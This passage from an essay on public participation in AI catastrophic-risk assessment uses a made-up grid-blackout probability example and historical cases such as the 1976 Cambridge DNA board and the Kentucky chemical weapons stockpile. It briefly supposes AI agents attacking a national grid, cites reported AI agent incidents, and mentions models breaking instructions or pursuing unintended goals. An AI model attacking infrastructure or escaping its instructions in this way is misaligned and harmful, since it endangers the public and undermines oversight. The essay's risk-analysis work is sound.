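Some assumptions are about matters inside a company that the public has no contact with. According to Wynne, Sellafield's operators gave misleading information about how much radioactivity they had discharged to an official inquiry in the early 1980s into childhood leukaemia near the plant. Nearby farmers could not have corrected those figures from observing their sheep. Similarly, an outsider who wants to know how often an unreleased AI model breaks its instructions needs the company's records or an employee willing to talk.

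Many people have contact with the other steps. Hospital staff know how quickly a ward notices an unusual infection, and an office worker who approves an AI agent's actions knows how carefully she reads them. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) suggests that members of the public notice a good deal in situations they can picture. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of AI going wrong, had eight specialists confirm the kind of failure each illustrated, and surveyed the public about them. Participants raised many different risks, although earlier work had suggested that people know of only a few. They were less aware of harm in the way companies develop these systems. This is roughly what one would expect if people notice what they come into contact with, although the survey did not test whether their perceptions were correct.

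Collins and Evans call these people "experience-based experts" because they regard "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms. They write that such experts "are not spread throughout the population but are found in small specialist groups". If they are right, the non-experts who have relevant contact are a few people with specialized experience, not the public at large.

### A grid engineer corrects one number

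Suppose assessors want to estimate the chance that AI agents cause a blackout that kills a very large number of people. (The case and its numbers are made up.) They estimate a 0.2 chance that agents attack the national electricity grid in a given year, a 0.5 chance that the agents get into the control systems, a 0.1 chance that staff fail to contain the attack, and a 0.3 chance that the blackout then causes mass deaths. Multiplying these, as in the virus example, gives a yearly risk of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003, or three in 1,000.

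The figure of 0.1 comes from an emergency plan in which crews drive to the substations and operate them by hand. Grid engineers object that most of the people who know how to do this have retired, and that the rest have only practised in one region at a time. The assessors ask the grid company to hold drills in several regions at once, and the crews fail half the drills. Raising the third figure from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the yearly risk 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015, five times as high. Over ten years, the chance of such a disaster rises from about 3% to about 14%.

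The engineers knew which number to doubt. They did not need to know anything about AI, and the figure of 0.5 came from the drills.

Their objection would have mattered even before the drills. If the assessors had thought there was a 30% chance that the engineers were right and the figure was 0.5, and a 70% chance that it was 0.1, their best estimate for the third step would have been 0.22, and the yearly risk would have been 0.0066, more than twice the original. A report that is probably wrong can therefore be worth checking if it concerns an important step and checking it takes little effort.

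How much a correction can raise the result depends on the original figure, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The assessors put the chance that agents break into control systems at 0.5, so a discovery about that step could at most double the result. A discovery about containment, which they give a 0.1 chance of failing, could multiply it by up to ten. Outsiders can therefore raise an estimate most where the assessors expect a safeguard to work nearly every time.

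Corrections can also cancel out. Suppose hospital staff show that their generators and fuel deliveries would keep patients alive for much longer than the assessors thought, so the last figure should be 0.06. The yearly risk is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.003, the same as the original estimate. But the assessors would now know that the weak point is the substations rather than the hospitals, which they could not have learned from the total, and they would have a better idea of where to spend money.

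### Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe

A critic could object that the crews' drill had no opponent, while an AI system attacking the grid might choose the coldest night of the year, cut the phone lines or send the crews to the wrong substation. Nobody has experience of such an attack, so an engineer's experience of storms and equipment failures could mislead her.

This objection is good against only some kinds of testimony. A crew that cannot run the substations in a drill will probably not manage it during an attack, which is harder, but a crew that passes the drill may still fail in an attack. Reports of weakness under ordinary conditions therefore carry over to a catastrophe much better than reports that everything works, and an assessor should give more weight to an engineer who says that the plan fails than to one who says that her team always copes.

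Specialists have never lived through an AI catastrophe either, so the objection weakens their estimates too. They have theories and experiments, but these are about how AI models behave and do not help them with substations.

In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to judge a danger with no track record. Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms, and some people feared it could create a new disease. Francis Pipkin, an associate dean whose committee approved the experiments, said that "it's never been done, so we don't know its consequences", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Rosovsky Approves DNA Research Lab*. He saw no reason to think the work was "ultra-dangerous".

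The city council asked a board of residents to consider whether the research could harm public health in the city. A membership list held by the National Library of Medicine includes a businessman who had been mayor, a structural engineer and a public health nurse, but also a doctor certified in infectious diseases, so the board was not wholly lay. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead safely under rules slightly stricter than the national ones. The next month the council made nearly all the board's recommendations law.

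According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules went beyond the national guidelines by requiring safety training for workers and representatives of laboratory technicians on the committees overseeing the research. A technician is more likely than a professor to know what people do when they drop a flask late on a Friday. The city could give people who had direct contact with the research a role in monitoring it even though nobody knew how dangerous it was.

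The board's conclusion seems to have been correct. In a later document, also in the National Library of Medicine, scientists who had been worried wrote that their fears had been exaggerated. They cited near-unanimous agreement among specialists that the widely used laboratory strain of bacteria could not colonise a normal human gut. The board could not have known this in advance, and Harvard's own committee had reached a similar verdict on its own. Scientists as different as George Wald and Matthew Meselson praised the board's work at the time, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. Their praise is evidence that the board listened carefully, though people could judge little else about its work in 1977.

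The Cambridge case therefore gives only modest support to the idea that lay people can assess an unprecedented danger. They can weigh testimony and improve how problems are detected, but there is no sign that the board improved anyone's estimate of how likely a new disease was.

### Some questions belong to specialists

Another objection is that the most important questions about catastrophic AI risk are technical. A grid engineer cannot say whether an AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend, or whether the developers could detect this, because these are questions about machine learning. Collins and Evans agree that in an esoteric science, only the scientists directly involved in a controversy can legitimately help to settle it. They write that there may be no more than a dozen such scientists.

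Outsiders can sometimes learn enough to take part, as the AIDS activists did. People living near a chemical weapons stockpile in Kentucky spent many years learning about ways to destroy the weapons. The National Academies' *Review Criteria for Successful Treatment of Hydrolysate* (2015) reports that the Army x-rayed shells of mustard agent there and found that about 60% would not drain properly. A citizens' commission studied the alternatives for two and a half years before agreeing to the use of explosives to destroy the shells, because it thought the original plan put workers in greater danger. Few people seem likely to spend that long on machine learning, and the models would have changed by the time they finished.

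Outsiders can still correct the other steps despite the objection, but their corrections can matter less. Suppose AI specialists disagree about whether the chance of an attack in a given year is 0.2 or 0.002. The original estimate of yearly risk is then between 0.003 and 0.00003, and the engineers' correction raises it to between 0.015 and 0.00015. The correction multiplies the estimate by five whichever specialists are right, so it is still useful for deciding whether to train crews or install better passwords. But the specialists' disagreement changes the estimate by a factor of 100, and the engineers cannot resolve it.

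The correction could even be irrelevant if, as some people who worry about AI expect, a catastrophe comes from a system so much more capable than humans that no human defence would work. The chance that staff fail to contain such a system is already close to 1, so the number of trained crews makes little difference. Local knowledge is most useful if the danger comes from systems that people have a reasonable chance of stopping, including today's.

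### Speed and secrecy

Public deliberation is slow, and some of the information in a catastrophic risk assessment would help an attacker. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that a citizens' assembly should not diagnose technical incidents, because the work requires specialised knowledge and has to be quick, and because sharing the details with an assembly could create new dangers. Xiyue proposes that citizens instead set the limits of emergency action in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them, and review afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately.

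This is a sensible division of work for an assembly, but the July incidents show that an individual outsider can raise a warning very quickly. Sinan Can Demir posted his warning while the AI agent was still running. That speed is a reason to give such people a phone number that is answered at all hours.

A government or company can also arrange for public involvement to begin automatically. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) describe six levels of public power over AI decisions. At the lowest, a company or government decides everything alone. At one of the higher levels, it commits in advance to start a binding public process whenever a certain condition arises, such as a plan to release a new model. They concede that such processes can be very slow, but think investment in better methods could speed them up. Faster processes would help with a decision about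 a release, which a company can postpone, but not with an attack that lasts three days.

The Kentucky case is a precedent for involving lay people when some of the information is secret. Residents had fought the Army's plan to burn the weapons, and in 1996 Congress stopped the money for the plant and told the Army to test at least two alternatives. The Army then held 13 meetings over five years with 32 people from the affected communities and states, who helped write the criteria for comparing the alternatives. According to the National Academies, four of them signed confidentiality agreements and watched, without a vote, the closed meetings in which officials ranked the technologies. They could not tell the others exactly what had happened, but they could report whether the officials had applied the agreed criteria properly.

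An AI company could let a few outsiders watch its risk assessment on the same terms, much as OpenAI let METR's investigators read its agents' messages. But while the four citizens could protect the process from cheating, they were not there to supply information the officials lacked.

The engineers in the example need to know even less. They don't have to learn anything about how an AI system might break in to say how many people can operate a substation by hand. Their answers need protecting, though, because a file of every weak point that grid staff have reported would be extremely useful to an attacker. Assessors who collect local knowledge about catastrophic risks would have to guard it like any other sensitive record, and could not publish everything others would need to check their work.

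### What the public can supply

People who favour public involvement disagree about what it is for. Some think that the public should supply values and leave the facts to experts. In *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, summarises a speech by Claudia Chwalisz, of the same organisation. According to the summary, "the experts can tell us what's possible", while public deliberation is needed to decide what is desirable. Xiyue likewise thinks that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear.

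There is a strong case for giving the public this role. Ovadya and colleagues think an authority has more reason to share a decision when it imposes burdens on others who cannot easily avoid them, and when its effects are large enough to justify the effort of sharing it. Their example is the safety standards that a company's model must meet before release. Nobody can opt out of a national blackout, so it is hard to see why the grid company or the AI company should decide alone that a yearly risk of 0.015 is acceptable. Limiting the public's role to value judgments also avoids the kind of mistake that happened with the MMR vaccine.

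The division works less well as a description of who knows what. "The crews cannot run the substations by hand" is a factual claim, whether a professor or an apprentice makes it. Experts also bring values into their estimates. Saeri and colleagues had a good practical reason to raise the financial threshold for a catastrophe, but they were also deciding how much money people would have to lose before the loss counted as a catastrophe.

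Even supporters of the division do not apply it strictly. In its speech, DemocracyNext praised local governments for their "context-specific expertise" in managing AI, which is knowledge of facts. Xiyue wants assemblies to review whether institutions acted legitimately in a crisis, and such a review of the Hugging Face attack would have to establish what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. Xiyue also writes that citizens can understand the basics of a technical incident, and objects only to having assemblies diagnose one. A citizens' assembly may be the wrong place to look for facts, but that does not settle whether to ask the engineers.

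Others believe that people outside the circle of official experts hold knowledge that would improve the assessment. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), describing work on participatory design, attributes such knowledge to people's experience of a technology and of the problem it is meant to solve. Ovadya and colleagues say a good public process should draw on information from the people most affected by a decision, as well as from specialists and the authorities. The grid engineers fit this view well. This view also has the best evidence of the three, because someone could check the fenced sheep, the childhood leukaemia and the patients who hid their medicines.

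The argument for lay knowledge is narrower than some of its supporters suggest. It applies to people who know a particular step, so it gives no reason to expect better estimates from a random sample of residents. Being affected by a technology is also different from knowing about it. A patient on a breathing machine would be among the first to suffer in a blackout and knows how long her battery lasts, but she knows no more than anyone else about whether crews can restore the power.

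The best examples in AI so far are of outsiders who detected an attack. No outsider has yet replaced a number in a published estimate of catastrophic risk, as the engineers do in the example. One reason may be that few such estimates break the danger into steps, so there is seldom a number to replace.

Another view is that lay people help mainly by changing which questions get asked, since, as Wynne argues, the public and the experts often disagree about which questions matter. In Kentucky, a resident at the Army's first meeting about burning the chemical weapons asked what would be left over afterwards. According to a participant quoted by the National Academies, the officials could not answer, and some residents who had come with an open mind began to think the plan was a bad idea. Asking the question took no special knowledge. It exposed a gap in the officials' preparation, though it did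 not prove that burning the weapons was dangerous. Waste remained a central issue for decades.

In the grid example, a shop assistant on a citizens' panel might ask why the assessors only consider an attack. The grid company plans to let its own AI system balance supply and demand, and that could go wrong by accident. By leaving this out, the assessors in effect gave it a probability of zero. Suppose they now estimate a 0.05 chance that the company's system makes a serious error in a given year. With their original figure of 0.1 for containment, the new pathway adds 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0015 to the yearly risk, which raises the original estimate by half.

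A missing pathway can matter more than any mistake in the existing numbers, so this kind of contribution has the largest potential effect. Anybody can make it, including people chosen by lot. But an assessor cannot check a question the way one can check a claim about gloves. Most new questions will lead to negligible pathways, and somebody has to spend time on each one. New pathways can also only increase the total, so an assessor who keeps adding them without revisiting the old figures will become steadily more alarmed. Specialists can notice omissions too, as Cremer and Kemp did when they objected that their colleagues had ignored the option of delaying AI.

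The evidence that framing by lay people makes assessments more accurate is weaker than the evidence for local knowledge. The People's Panel on AI asked for attention to several subjects that the Bletchley summit had neglected, but nobody has checked whether an assessment that covered them would have been better. Testing this would be fairly easy. Assessors could list the pathways they have considered, ask a panel what is missing, and have separate specialists judge which additions belong in the assessment, without knowing who suggested what.

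The two kinds of contribution also affect each other. The shop assistant's pathway ends with the same crews at the same substations, so the engineers' correction applies to it too. With 0.5 for containment, the pathway adds 0.0075 to the yearly risk instead of 0.0015, which brings the total for both pathways to about 0.022. The assessors needed both contributions to get from 0.003 to that figure.
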